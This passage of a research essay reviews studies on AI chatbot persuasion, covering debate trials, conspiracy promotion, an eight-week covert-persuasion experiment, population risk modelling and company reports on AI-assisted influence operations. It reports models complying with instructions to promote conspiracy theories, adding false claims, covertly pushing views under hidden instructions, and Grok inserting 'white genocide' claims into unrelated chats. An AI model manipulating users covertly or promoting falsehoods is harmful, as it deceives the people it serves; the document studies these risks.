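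All the persuaders were strangers to the people they talked to. By contrast, the local leaders who passed on the radio's message in Rwanda seem to have recruited people face to face. A chatbot that is more persuasive than a stranger in a text chat may still be less persuasive than someone people know and trust.

### Does more information explain the advantage?

Hackenburg and colleagues think AI models persuade people mainly by giving them a lot of information. In the 2025 trials, each additional fact-checkable claim was associated with 0.3 more points of persuasion. In the 2026 trials, the AI made about 37 such claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when the researchers slowed it down. Across 13 sets of conversations, some with humans and some with AI, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in average persuasiveness.

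Besides changing the number of claims, slowing the AI made people enjoy the conversations less and feel less understood, which might explain some of the lost effect. But their ratings of the arguments and of how much they had learned fell nearly twice as far, which fits the explanation based on information.

The tie with the debaters is harder to explain by the number of claims. Coaching led the debaters to make about 1.6 more claims per conversation, a rise of 54%, which implies a total of about 4.6. Yet they were as persuasive as the slowed AI, which made 12. Each of their claims was evidently more persuasive on average, perhaps because they chose better ones.

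Two other sets of trials produced conflicting evidence on the importance of facts. Waldron (2026) reports in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* that when David Rand and colleagues stopped a chatbot from using facts in trials about election candidates, it became far less persuasive. But Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, point out that such a ban could make a model worse at conversation in general. It is hard to say anything sensible about a candidate's policies without mentioning facts about them.

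Chen and colleagues tested seven models on 19,145 Americans in August and November 2025. The participants discussed either raising the minimum wage or letting illegal immigrants pay the lower college fees that states charge their own residents. The researchers told some chatbots only to persuade. They told others to persuade by using information, with the instructions that Hackenburg and colleagues had found most effective.

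Overall, the information instructions made no difference. They seemed to make Anthropic's Claude models and xAI's Grok slightly more persuasive, but they made OpenAI's models less persuasive. GPT-5 raised agreement with its side by 20.4 percentage points with only the plain instruction and by 11.0 points with the information instructions.

The researchers also used an LLM to rate 4,790 conversations for ten strategies. Citing named sources and numbers had no clear link with how much people's views changed. The strongest link was with calls to action, such as urging someone to phone their state representative. But a chatbot may urge action because the person already seems convinced, so this link doesn't show that calls to action persuade people.

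The results for different instructions are stronger evidence than the ratings, because the researchers assigned the instructions at random. They show that telling a model to use more facts does not always make it more persuasive. The volume of information probably explains much of why AI is more persuasive than humans who type slowly, but it is a weaker predictor of which of two AI models will be more persuasive.

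Chen and colleagues also compared the chatbots with a campaign-style video of 30 to 60 seconds. On college fees, the chatbots raised support by 20.3 percentage points and the video by 13.5. The typical chatbot wrote 614 words, far more than a speaker can say in a minute, so the amount of material may also explain part of the difference. The percentage-point figures count people who switched sides, so they are not comparable with shifts on a scale from 0 to 100.

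### True claims and false ones

In the 2025 trials, an automated fact-checker rated 81% of the chatbots' claims as more accurate than not, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. But the changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%.

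Hackenburg and colleagues estimated the effect of a chatbot that combined everything that made chatbots persuasive. It would move people by 15.9 points on average, and those who started out opposed by 26.5 points. It would make about 22 claims per conversation, and nearly 30% of them would be inaccurate, compared with 16% in the average condition.

The chatbots don't seem to have persuaded people by making false claims. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more convincing. Rand suspects that a model pushed to produce more and more claims runs out of true ones and starts to make things up. In the 2026 trials, whether people felt that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false.

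Accuracy matters more when the conclusion is false. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A chatbot then argued for or against the theory. A version of GPT-4o without its safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 points when it argued against. The ordinary version had similar effects in both directions.

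The researchers then told the ordinary version to use only accurate and truthful arguments. It still lowered belief by 11.0 points, but it now raised belief by only 4.6, down from 11.9. Part of the drop came from the roughly 15% of conversations in which the model was told to promote a theory but did not. In many of these, it began by giving accurate information and ended up arguing against the theory.

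About nine in ten of the theories were false, so a model that had to stick to the truth had little material, whereas on policy questions each side can usually find plenty of true things to say. Even when the chatbots argued for the conspiracy theories, most of what they said was accurate. They misled people by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out the context. A chatbot could mislead people about a minority in the same way, for example by describing one real crime after another by refugees and never mentioning anyone else's, and a fact-checker who tested each sentence would find no errors.

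The newer models behaved differently depending on their developer. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to promote a conspiracy theory, it usually argued against it instead, and belief fell by 14.0 points. Claude Opus 4.6, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and xAI's Grok 4 mostly complied and raised belief by 16 to 23 points.

In the same set of trials, people who came to believe a theory did not necessarily want to spread it. The researchers asked participants to write a social media post about their theory and say how likely they were to share it. The share of people willing to post in favour of the theory fell by 24 percentage points after a chatbot argued against it, and rose by at most 9 points after one argued for it. People may fear looking foolish if they share something doubtful. This would limit how far a chatbot's influence spreads from its users to their friends, though the posts were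 imaginary and real ones might differ.

### Paid attention, polite answers and weak opinions

One objection to all these trials is that the researchers paid people for their attention. In the 2026 trials they paid about £12 an hour, and few people would spend 14 minutes on a stranger's political argument without being paid.

Participants in the 2025 trials showed some interest of their own, since they could stop after two exchanges and still collect their fee but went on for seven on average. However, they had already signed up for a survey, unlike people who ignore a campaign's message. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that the number of people a message reaches may matter more than how persuasive it is. The trials are therefore a better guide to what happens when people choose to talk to a chatbot than when a chatbot approaches them.

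A second objection is that participants may guess what the researchers hope to find and answer to please them. This can't easily explain why the AI beat the debaters, since people who talked to a debater could guess the purpose just as well. Costello and colleagues add that participants who wanted to please would have claimed to be more willing to share the conspiracy theories as well as to believe them more strongly.

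Hackenburg and colleagues also contacted their participants again, typically ten months after the conversation. The AI's effect on policy views had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 but was still detectable. People are unlikely to remember for ten months what a researcher wanted to hear, so at least part of the original change was real. The other 11 points could be real changes of mind that faded, or answers that were never quite sincere.

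The third objection is that people may have had only weak opinions on these subjects. Few voters have thought hard about every policy proposal in a survey, and Costello and colleagues chose people who were unsure. One of their participants was 49% confident that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour. After talking with a chatbot that argued for the theory, the participant was 99% confident and wrote that people needed to stand up to those in power. After a second conversation, in which the chatbot corrected its false claims, the participant's confidence fell to 10%. Because the participant changed their mind twice in one sitting, they probably had no firm view at the start.

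Opinions of presidential candidates are a harder test of persuasion. Before the 2024 election in the United States, Rand and colleagues had chatbots argue for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in conversations with 2,306 Americans. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that support for the chatbot's candidate rose by 2 to 3 points out of 100. When a chatbot argued for Harris, likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards her.

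The researchers found much larger effects on other questions. In Canada and Poland, voters who opposed the chatbot's candidate moved by about 10 points, and the effect exceeded 10 points in Massachusetts, where the question was whether to legalise psychedelic drugs. Americans had been hearing about Trump for years and may have had less left to learn about him. The places differ in other ways, but the pattern suggests people with firm opinions change them less.

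Still, the shift of 3.9 points was about four times the effect of traditional advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020, according to Waldron, and about a third of the chatbots' effect remained a month later. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) notes that the participants knew the AI would try to persuade them.

Chatbots can also weaken belief in conspiracy theories among people who already hold them. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, recruited believers within days of the attempt to assassinate Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. A chatbot that argued against their theories reduced belief by about 7 points after each event. After Kirk's death the reduction was 0.37 SD, about three times as large as the shift in policy views when people switched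 to X's ranked feed. But the researchers measured belief only minutes after the conversation, and the theories were so new that people had had little time to grow attached to them.

Outside an experiment, people will also hear warnings about AI and arguments from the other side. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that reading a short warning before the conversation helped participants resist persuasion. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that ChatGPT was less able to correct people's mistakes about economics when they thought it was politically biased. Many people would presumably also suspect bias in a chatbot that openly argued for hatred of a minority, but they might not suspect it in one that seemed neutral.

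### Hostility and support for violence

Most trials measure people's views on policies, candidates or factual claims. They provide little evidence on whether a chatbot can make people hate an ethnic group, see its members as less than human or approve of attacks on them.

The trial after Kirk's death also measured support for political violence. The average score was 12.1 among people whose chatbot had argued against their conspiracy theory and 12.0 among those who had discussed something unrelated. Costello and colleagues note that support was already close to the lowest possible score, which left little room for it to fall. The chatbot was also used to correct beliefs about the killing, so the result does not show what a chatbot could do if told to make violence seem justified.

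Feelings about other groups may be harder to change than opinions. *Facilitating the Integration of LLMs Into Online Experiments With Simple Chat* (2025) describes an experiment by Walter in which people talked with GPT-4o for six minutes about American support for Ukraine. In one group, the chatbot encouraged people to take a more moderate view, but this had only a modest effect on hostility between political camps. Similarly, the experiment on X's ranked feed changed people's views on policy but not their hostility towards the other party.

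Burtell and Woodside's distinction between opinions and attitudes may explain this. A few new facts can change how someone answers a question about college fees, but dislike of a group often comes from family, friends and experience as well as from factual beliefs. If so, a shift of 10 points on a policy question is a poor guide to how far the same chatbot could increase hatred. However, there is little evidence for this, and a six-minute chat that tries to calm people down may differ from one that tries to frighten them.

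Changing people's opinions may also not change their behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports trials in which chatbots tried to get people in Britain to sign real petitions, including one on child poverty, or to give money. Hackenburg and colleagues cite this work as evidence that a chatbot's effects on attitudes and actions can be unrelated, and that conversations full of information are less effective at getting people to act. The persuasion route requires changes in both attitudes and actions, and an attack, unlike signing a petition, carries a risk of prison or injury.

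Ethics limits how researchers can fill this gap. Costello and colleagues asked for imaginary posts because they thought it wrong to lead people to publish conspiracy theories, and a trial designed to make people approve of arson would be much harder to justify. But researchers could learn more from the trials they already run. Chen and colleagues had chatbots argue against lower college fees for illegal immigrants, then asked participants only about the fees. With a few more questions, they could have found out whether participants had also come to dislike immigrants.

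## From a single conversation to a whole population

A trial measures how much a chatbot moves the people who talk to it. The effect on a population also depends on how many people the chatbot reaches, how long the change lasts, and how much of it opposing messages undo. As a rough formula:

average change = share of people reached × effect on each of them × share of the effect that lasts × share that survives opposing messages

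Most trials measure only how far a conversation initially moves the people who take part. Suppose that effect is 10 points, and a campaign gets 10% of voters to talk to the chatbot. If 40% of the effect remains by polling day, and the other side's arguments have undone half of that, the average voter has moved by 0.1 × 10 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 points.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes and its operator has secretly told it to persuade them. The researchers built a chatbot service much like ChatGPT on two commercial-grade models and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. After participants had used it for four weeks, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 of them to different versions.

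For the next eight weeks, 1,422 people used a chatbot with hidden instructions about universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment to everyone with no conditions. The chatbot was to argue against whatever position the person already held, but only when the subject fitted naturally, at most once per conversation, and in one or two sentences. The researchers chose UBI because few Americans have firm views on it and it is easy to bring up when someone mentions jobs or money. They paid everyone to have at least ten conversations a week, on any subject.

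The other participants used an ordinary version. At the end, some of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view of UBI.

The eight weeks of covert argument moved people's views by 0.034 standard deviations, and the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. Velez and colleagues also treated a question about paying every adult $1,500 a month as if it were a referendum. Covert argument shifted the vote by 1 percentage point (95% interval −1.6 to 3.7), and the open conversation by 21 points (16.9 to 24.9).

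If both effects lasted equally long, an open conversation that reached only 5% of people would therefore shift the national vote by 21 × 0.05 ≈ 1 point, as much as covert influence on everyone. The 1-point estimate is very uncertain, but the more precise figures, in standard deviations, give a break-even point of 0.034 ÷ 0.36, or about 9% of people. Nobody knows whether the two effects last equally long, because the researchers cancelled a planned follow-up survey when they saw how small the covert effect was.

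The effect was small partly because the chatbot seldom had an opening to bring up UBI. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people assigned to it never encountered the subject. But the lack of openings can't be the whole explanation. Assignment to the covert chatbot raised the share of people who heard its argument by 51 percentage points, so the effect on those who heard it was about 0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 SD, still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings heard the argument more than twice as often as those with the fewest, yet they were no more persuaded. A passing remark is probably much weaker than a sustained argument. The sentences about UBI came to a median of 54 words per covert conversation, against 212 in the open one.

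A slanted chatbot had more influence when people were already discussing the subject. Before the main experiment, Velez and colleagues paid participants to talk to the chatbot about social media. The chatbot gave some of them a balanced account and had hidden instructions to be more positive with others. The slanted version moved views by 0.17 SD, and 0.10 SD remained three weeks later. This is nearly half the effect of open persuasion about UBI, though the subject was different. A company trying to influence opinion covertly might therefore achieve more by slanting its answers to political questions than by slipping politics into conversations about work, though how much more would depend on how often people ask such questions.

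### How many people ask chatbots about politics

According to a Pew survey summarised in Ground News' *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 49% of American adults use AI chatbots, up from 33% in 2024, and 44% use ChatGPT. If a chatbot with ChatGPT's reach had covert instructions like those in the experiment, and its users responded the same way, the national vote on UBI would shift by about 0.4 points.

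Far fewer people get news from chatbots than from social media and video networks. Across the countries surveyed in the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), 10% of people use chatbots for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier, and only 1% call a chatbot their main source. Social media and video networks are a source of news for 54%, according to The Online Citizen's *Social media overtakes news websites globally as trust falls to record low* (2026).

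The gap is similar in the United States. Verasight's *AI chatbots are rarely used as a daily news source* (2026) reports that 19% of adults there get news from chatbots at least sometimes, while 75% get it from social media. Pew Research Center's *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT* put the chatbot figure at 9%, based on an August 2025 survey. The surveys came from different pollsters, so the difference may not mean that use doubled within a year, and Press Gazette reports that the Reuters Institute found no rise in weekly use in Britain or the United States.

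In October 2026, 8% of American adults said they were using chatbots to find information about that year's elections (*Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information*, 2026). Conversation records also suggest that politics is a small part of what people discuss with chatbots. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations with its chatbot Claude from one week in September. About 5.75% of American conversations touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and 0.51% concerned elections or voting. People asked whom or what to vote for in only about 0.01%.

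These shares rose sharply as the vote approached. On Election Day about 10% of American conversations with Claude touched on politics and more than 5% concerned elections or voting, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). Most people wanted information, but they were much more likely to ask for help deciding how to vote in judicial races and on ballot measures. Voters often know little about these contests, so a chatbot's slant could matter more there than in a race for president. Claude's users may differ from those of more popular chatbots.

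People discuss the subjects most closely connected with ethnic violence even less often. In the eight-week experiment, immigration came up in only 0.3% of conversations. The people with the covert chatbot had about 65 conversations each, so a chatbot meant to argue against immigrants instead of UBI would have had about one chance to do so for every five people.

### What a persuaded voter costs

Someone who wants to persuade people openly with a chatbot has to get them to start talking to it. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, estimated what this costs. They first compared chatbots with videos in two trials with 10,417 people and found them about equally persuasive. In the first trial, both raised support for lower college fees for illegal immigrants by about 13 percentage points, and about 5 points of that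 increase remained a month later.

The researchers then tried three ways of recruiting people for conversations. Each conversation cost $3.68 through advertisements on Meta's platforms that invited people to chat, and $2.64 through advertisements there that offered them $1 to do so. The researchers priced the same conversation at $2.39 on Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. If it takes 20 conversations to gain one lasting supporter (5 points out of 100), the cost per supporter is about $74 with the first kind of advertisement, $53 with the second and $48 on Prolific.

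Chen and colleagues estimated that ordinary campaigning costs $100 per person persuaded, but this figure depends heavily on how much of a video's effect in a trial would survive if people saw it as an unskippable YouTube advertisement. They asked 12 experts, whose answers ranged from 1% to 60%, with a median of 14%. They used the lowest answer. At 1%, the lasting effect of 5 percentage points shrinks to 0.05 points, so a campaign has to show the advertisement 2,000 times to persuade one person, at about 5 cents a time. With the median answer, the same calculation gives about $7.

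They made no such reduction for the chatbot, assuming it would be as persuasive outside a trial as in one. They acknowledge this may be too generous, since people who came from the Meta advertisements engaged less with the chatbot than people on Prolific. The trials also used older models. In the 2026 trials by Chen and colleagues, chatbots were clearly more persuasive than campaign videos, which would lower the cost of persuading someone by chatbot. But the uncertainty about advertisements is much larger than that improvement, so the estimates don't establish that chatbots are cheaper.

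The figures on recruitment are more reliable, because the researchers observed them directly. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement offering $1, only 73 sent the chatbot at least two messages. At that rate, showing it to 130 million Americans would produce about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes, or about 0.04% of the people who saw it. This would cost roughly $4 million at the prices the researchers paid. American campaigns spent $1.9 billion on online political advertising in the 2024 election cycle, according to AEI, a think tank, so a shortage of people willing to talk to the chatbot would limit them long before the cost did.

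Felix Simon, one of the sceptics who had argued that demand limits misinformation, applies the same reasoning to chatbots in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026). He accepts that AI models can persuade people, but thinks getting their attention is harder. Recruitment for the eight-week experiment is another example. Velez and colleagues emailed almost five million voters to offer a free chatbot and payment for using it, and 4,423 enrolled, fewer than one in a thousand.

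This limit applies mainly to newcomers. A company with hundreds of millions of users already has their attention, and a companion chatbot already has the attention of someone who talks to it every evening. The need to recruit an audience therefore reduces the threat from campaigns and propagandists much more than the threat from the companies that run popular chatbots.

### Fading and counterarguments

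The gap between the 1-point and 21-point effects narrows if open persuasion fades while covert persuasion continues. In the college fees trial, the effect fell from 13 points to 5 in a month. If the 21-point effect shrank in the same proportion, about 8 points would remain. A campaign relying on one open conversation would then have to reach about one person in eight, instead of one in twenty, to match a covert chatbot that kept its effect at 1 point.

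Covert influence might also build up over years. Velez and colleagues asked everyone a question about UBI each week and found no sign that the effect was growing, but the weekly estimates were too imprecise to rule out a slow increase. The covert effect was somewhat larger among people whose conversations had given the AI an opening for a passing remark in the 24 hours before the final survey. These people may differ from the rest, but the pattern suggests that the influence of such a remark wears off within days.

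Opposing messages can undo even a large change in belief. In the conspiracy trials by Costello and colleagues, a later correction reversed the beliefs that a chatbot had promoted. If two campaigns with equally good chatbots reach the same voters, they will probably cancel much of each other's gains. This might not happen with hatred of a minority, which may have loud promoters and few people willing to argue back. A covert slant can also escape rebuttal until someone notices it.

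### Small shifts and rare attackers

A small change in average opinion could matter if it greatly increased the number of people at the extreme. Suppose that readiness for violence follows a bell curve, and that only people at least 4 SD above the average carry out attacks. That is about 3.2 people in every 100,000. Now suppose everyone's readiness rises by 0.12 SD, the amount by which X's ranked feed shifted people's policy views. The threshold is then 3.88 SD above the new average, and about 5.2 people in every 100,000 are beyond it, which is about 65% more attackers.

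Under this model, a trial that finds no average effect may still not rule out a large rise in the number of attackers. In the experiment by Stray and colleagues, changing the order of people's feeds had no clear effect on support for violence, but the 95% interval extended to a rise of 0.055 SD. If readiness for violence rose by that much, the number of attackers would rise by about 26%. A simple trial would need about 39,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.02 SD, which would mean 9% more attackers.

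The result depends on who moves and by how much, as some variations show.

| What changes | Change in the average | Change in the number of attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's readiness rises by 0.12 SD | 0.12 SD | +65% |
| Only people within 2 SD of the average move, by 0.126 SD each | 0.12 SD | None |
| Attitudes shift by 0.12 SD, but readiness rises by only a tenth as much | 0.012 SD | +5% |
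| The average stays the same, but people spread out by 3% | None | +63% |
| A random 5% of people move by 0.36 SD | 0.018 SD | +17% |
| Everyone moves by 0.018 SD | 0.018 SD | +8% |

If only moderates move, the number of attackers doesn't change, because a person who goes from slightly hostile to a little more hostile is still far from the threshold. Some evidence suggests that people with stronger views move less. In the eight-week experiment, the open conversation seemed to have a smaller effect on people further from the middle of the scale, though this depended on how the researchers analysed the data. Covert argument had about the same effect on people near the middle as on those further from it.

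However, the chatbots in that experiment argued against what people already believed, whereas a hostile person would become more dangerous by moving further in the direction they already lean. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* tested both directions in conversations about issues such as housing and immigration. The conversations made people less confident in their views for up to 21 days, but there was no evidence that they could make people more confident. If the same is true of hatred, a chatbot may be better at making moderates doubt their views than at making extremists more certain of theirs, although confidence in a view on housing may have little to do with willingness to burn down a hotel.

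Readiness for violence may also not change when attitudes do, as the experiment by Stray and colleagues suggested. If readiness rises by a tenth as much as the attitude, the increase in attackers drops from 65% to 5%. Nobody has measured this ratio for chatbots, and it could well be zero for the policy views that most trials study.

The bell curve is an assumption. Surveys can show that it describes the middle of the population, but they include almost nobody at 4 SD. Under a logistic distribution, which looks much like a bell curve in the middle but has thicker tails, the same 0.12 SD shift would raise the number of attackers by only about 24%.

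Null results are even less reassuring if the model's other assumptions are wrong. If social media pushes people apart, as Bursztyn and colleagues suggest it did in Russia, the number of extremists can grow while the average stays the same. In the last two rows of the table, both changes move the average by 0.018 SD, but the one concentrated in a few people produces about twice as many new attackers. It would produce even more if hostile people were more likely to talk to the chatbot. The Reuters Institute found that 16% of people on the far left and 15% on the far right use chatbots for news each week, compared with 10% of everyone. Very few people in either group are violent, and the Institute attributes their higher use to a greater interest in news.

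The 65% figure is therefore not a forecast. The same shift of 0.12 SD could mean many additional attackers or none, so average results can neither establish nor rule out an increase.

### How chatbots differ from feeds

Feeds and chatbots differ in ways that affect both how many people they reach and how they might lead to violence.

| | Feed | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts the contact | The platform, which can show people subjects they never asked about | Usually the user, with a question or a task |
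| Whether users see one another | Yes, through posts, comments and likes | No, unless someone shares a conversation |
| Who controls the message | Users write the posts and the company's software ranks them | The company that trains and instructs the model, or anyone who runs an open model |

The Reuters Institute points out that people often come across news on social media by accident, while using a chatbot for news is more deliberate. A feed can show a rumour about refugees to someone who opened the app to look at holiday photographs. The amount of politics on social media and chatbots may be similar. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* cites Facebook executives' past estimate that political content made up about 6% of what people saw. That is close to the 5.75% of Claude conversations that touched on politics in September, though the categories differ.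 But most of the people in those Claude conversations had chosen the subject themselves. Free Systems also found that only 3% of political conversations in April and May 2026 ended in advice or a recommendation.

Chatbot users don't see one another, so chatbots mostly can't lead to violence by helping people coordinate. In Germany, deleting hateful posts seems to have reduced attacks by groups without changing average attitudes to refugees. A chatbot can't introduce two men who both want to attack a refugee home, or show either of them a hundred approving comments from neighbours. It can tell a user that many people agree with him, but he has only the chatbot's word for it. The best evidence on feeds and violence is therefore a poor guide to chatbots. Privacy could make persuasion more dangerous, though, because no friend or stranger is there to object.

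A company has much more control over a chatbot's message than over a feed's, because whoever writes the chatbot's instructions can change what it tells all its users at once. Velez and colleagues give the example of Grok, which in May 2025 began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments.

Users noticed Grok's behaviour because it was so blatant, but subtler efforts may also be hard to hide. In the eight-week experiment, people with the covert chatbot were slightly more likely to think it was biased and trying to persuade them. They used it about as much as others but were less willing to keep using it afterwards or recommend it to a friend. Outsiders can also check a chatbot by asking it the same questions every week and looking for changes in its answers. This works less well for models that people run on their own computers,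 where no outsider can see the instructions.

Some products have combined the two technologies. In September 2025 Meta launched Vibes and OpenAI launched Sora, each with a feed of AI-generated videos, though OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it was shutting down the Sora app. Grok's replies in public threads on X are another example. Such products can show people messages they didn't ask for, along with how others have reacted.

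The eight-week experiment gives a hint of how much a feed could add to a chatbot's reach. After five weeks, only a third of the people with the covert chatbot had encountered an argument about UBI. Velez and colleagues then added an economic news story to the chatbot's daily digest and put suggested topics on its home page. Within three weeks the share had reached 60%, which they estimate would otherwise have taken 11 more weeks. But the researchers gave everyone the same suggestions, so the experiment can't show how much the suggestions added to the argument's effect. Users also couldn't see one another, whereas they would in a feed that generated its own posts.

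## AI systems in use: propaganda, elections and attackers

Propagandists mostly use AI to write articles and posts for websites and social media accounts. Researchers can count these, but it is much harder to find out whether they persuaded anyone.

### A propaganda site that switched to AI

DC Weekly looked like an American news site but was part of a Russian influence operation. At first it copied articles from other sites almost word for word. In September 2023 its operators began using an OpenAI model to rewrite articles with a political slant. They sometimes published the model's notes by mistake, including a note that an article took a cynical tone towards the US government and NATO. Researchers used these notes to help date the switch to AI.

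Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, compared the site's articles from before and after the switch. Afterwards, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in its busier earlier period. It also covered a wider range of subjects and wrote more about guns and crime, even allowing for its coverage of the wars in Ukraine and Israel. The researchers can't rule out other changes at the same time, such as the operators hiring more staff.

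To test persuasion, Wack and colleagues chose ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period and ran a survey experiment with 880 Americans. Articles from both periods made readers agree more with the author's main claim. The AI-assisted ones were slightly less persuasive, but the difference could be due to chance. Readers found the site equally credible in both periods.

The model therefore seems to have helped the operators publish more without making their articles less convincing. The study doesn't show whether more people came to believe the articles, because the survey gave people articles they might never have opened, and the study did not measure how many readers the extra articles attracted. The model was also an early one, and the articles could not answer a reader's objections as a chatbot can.

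DC Weekly's best-known success was a false story that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of people repeated it on social media, and so did members of Congress. Wack and colleagues describe the site's invented stories as carefully crafted, and think the stream of rewritten news served mainly to make the site look genuine.

### What AI companies have found

AI companies can see what their own users ask for, so they can detect operations that outsiders might never connect with AI. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Most of the propaganda it found drew little or no engagement from real people. Anthropic chose its most notable cases, so typical operations may have achieved even less. But it stopped some of the reported operations before they could build an audience.

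Companies also can't see what happens with models that people run on their own computers. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. The model refused, but the user's later status reports suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without it. The reports described a wider effort with at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and locally run AI models.

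Both companies rate operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from Category One (content confined to a single community on one platform) to Category Six. The scale measures how far content spreads, not whether anyone believes it.

How far propaganda spreads seems to depend more on who posts it than on who wrote it. In one Russian-linked operation, a user had ChatGPT write seven tweets from a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on different X accounts. The most-viewed tweet had over 150,000 views and came from an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least-viewed had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers. This fits the argument of Simon, Altay and Mercier that attention is scarcer than content.

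AI may also be only a small part of an influence operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a self-styled institute whose website claimed that its experts included famous scholars. OpenAI checked 36 of the site's articles and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write posts promoting the site, which typically got few views.

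The widest reach that Anthropic found came through state media and other broadcasters that already had an audience. In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking user saved work by having Claude write pro-Russian material, which a local radio station broadcast every day to its existing listeners.

The same user asked Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the user turned to claims from anonymous sources instead. A false accusation like this could lead to violence without changing public opinion, because only the security forces would have to believe it. In a separate case, Iranian state-aligned users spread aggressive content about the Bahá'í, a persecuted religious minority. Anthropic does not report that an attack followed in either case.

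One operation did use AI for conversation. People whom Anthropic linked to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an opposition group, had Claude read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and copy his style. They then used it to hold live political conversations with his contacts, who, as far as Anthropic knows, did not realise the account was AI-assisted. A chatbot impersonating someone people trust could be more persuasive than the strangers in most trials, but Anthropic has no evidence on whether these contacts changed their minds.

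### Looking for a fake consensus

In Science in January 2026, Schroeder and colleagues discussed swarms of AI agents, which would be more advanced than most of these operations. The agents would keep lasting identities, vary what they say, adapt as people respond and work across several platforms, so hundreds of them could look like independent people who happen to agree.

Schroeder and colleagues present the harms as conditional, and they acknowledge that Russia's 2016 Twitter campaign, which used human-run accounts, had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. They think AI could overcome the limits of cost and speed that held such campaigns back. But 1% of users saw 70% of the Russian campaign's content, and cheaper content would not by itself reach the other 99%.

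*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), a paper from October on the risks in Africa, finds no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms are running influence operations at scale. People do use AI to run networks of fake accounts or to write the accounts' posts. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), for example, describes Chinese users who posed as Americans angry that data centres were raising their electricity bills.

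| Operation | How it imitated public opinion | Reach | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial platform aimed at Malaysia | About 1,000 fake X accounts | No evidence of spread into real communities | Anthropic |
| French advertising agency | About 70 fake news sites, with more than 250 X accounts commenting | Little observable engagement | Anthropic |
| Network linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates | About 300 fake influencer accounts | Several platforms; wider impact unconfirmed | Anthropic |
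| Political campaign in Kenya | Batches of 50 tweets written to look spontaneous | No real audience | Anthropic |
| Campaign for an alleged cult leader held in Argentina | Fake comments under the campaign's own articles | Few reactions on Facebook, but some articles appeared on regional news sites | OpenAI |
| Chinese campaign about American data centres | Comments by supposed Americans | Little or no engagement | OpenAI |

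The Malaysian case comes closest to a swarm. A platform that Anthropic linked to a technology company in Istanbul used Claude to build tools for running fake accounts. The accounts behaved like ordinary users for a while before joining a campaign. The platform used census and voter records to target disputes about race, religion and royalty in all 222 parliamentary constituencies. One request was for a million artificial views on the prime minister's account.

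A recommender system might also count fake engagement as real interest and show the posts to more people. The platform's own dashboards recorded millions of interactions for one senior official, but Anthropic could not verify the figures.

Even if an operation reached many people, that would not show that faking a consensus works. The companies' reports document attempts to do so, but they include no surveys of what people thought their neighbours believed, so they do not show that anyone was misled.

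*Generative Propaganda* (Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues, 2025) found that people who work against propaganda in Taiwan take the danger from AI seriously, and see deception as one part of a broader effort to distort how common particular views appear online. In India, by contrast, people who made political content with AI often left its use obvious, to reduce legal and reputational risks. The study also found that AI was useful for working across languages and evading detection. Like the study of DC Weekly, these findings suggest that AI saves labour rather than making propaganda more persuasive.

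### AI-generated content in elections

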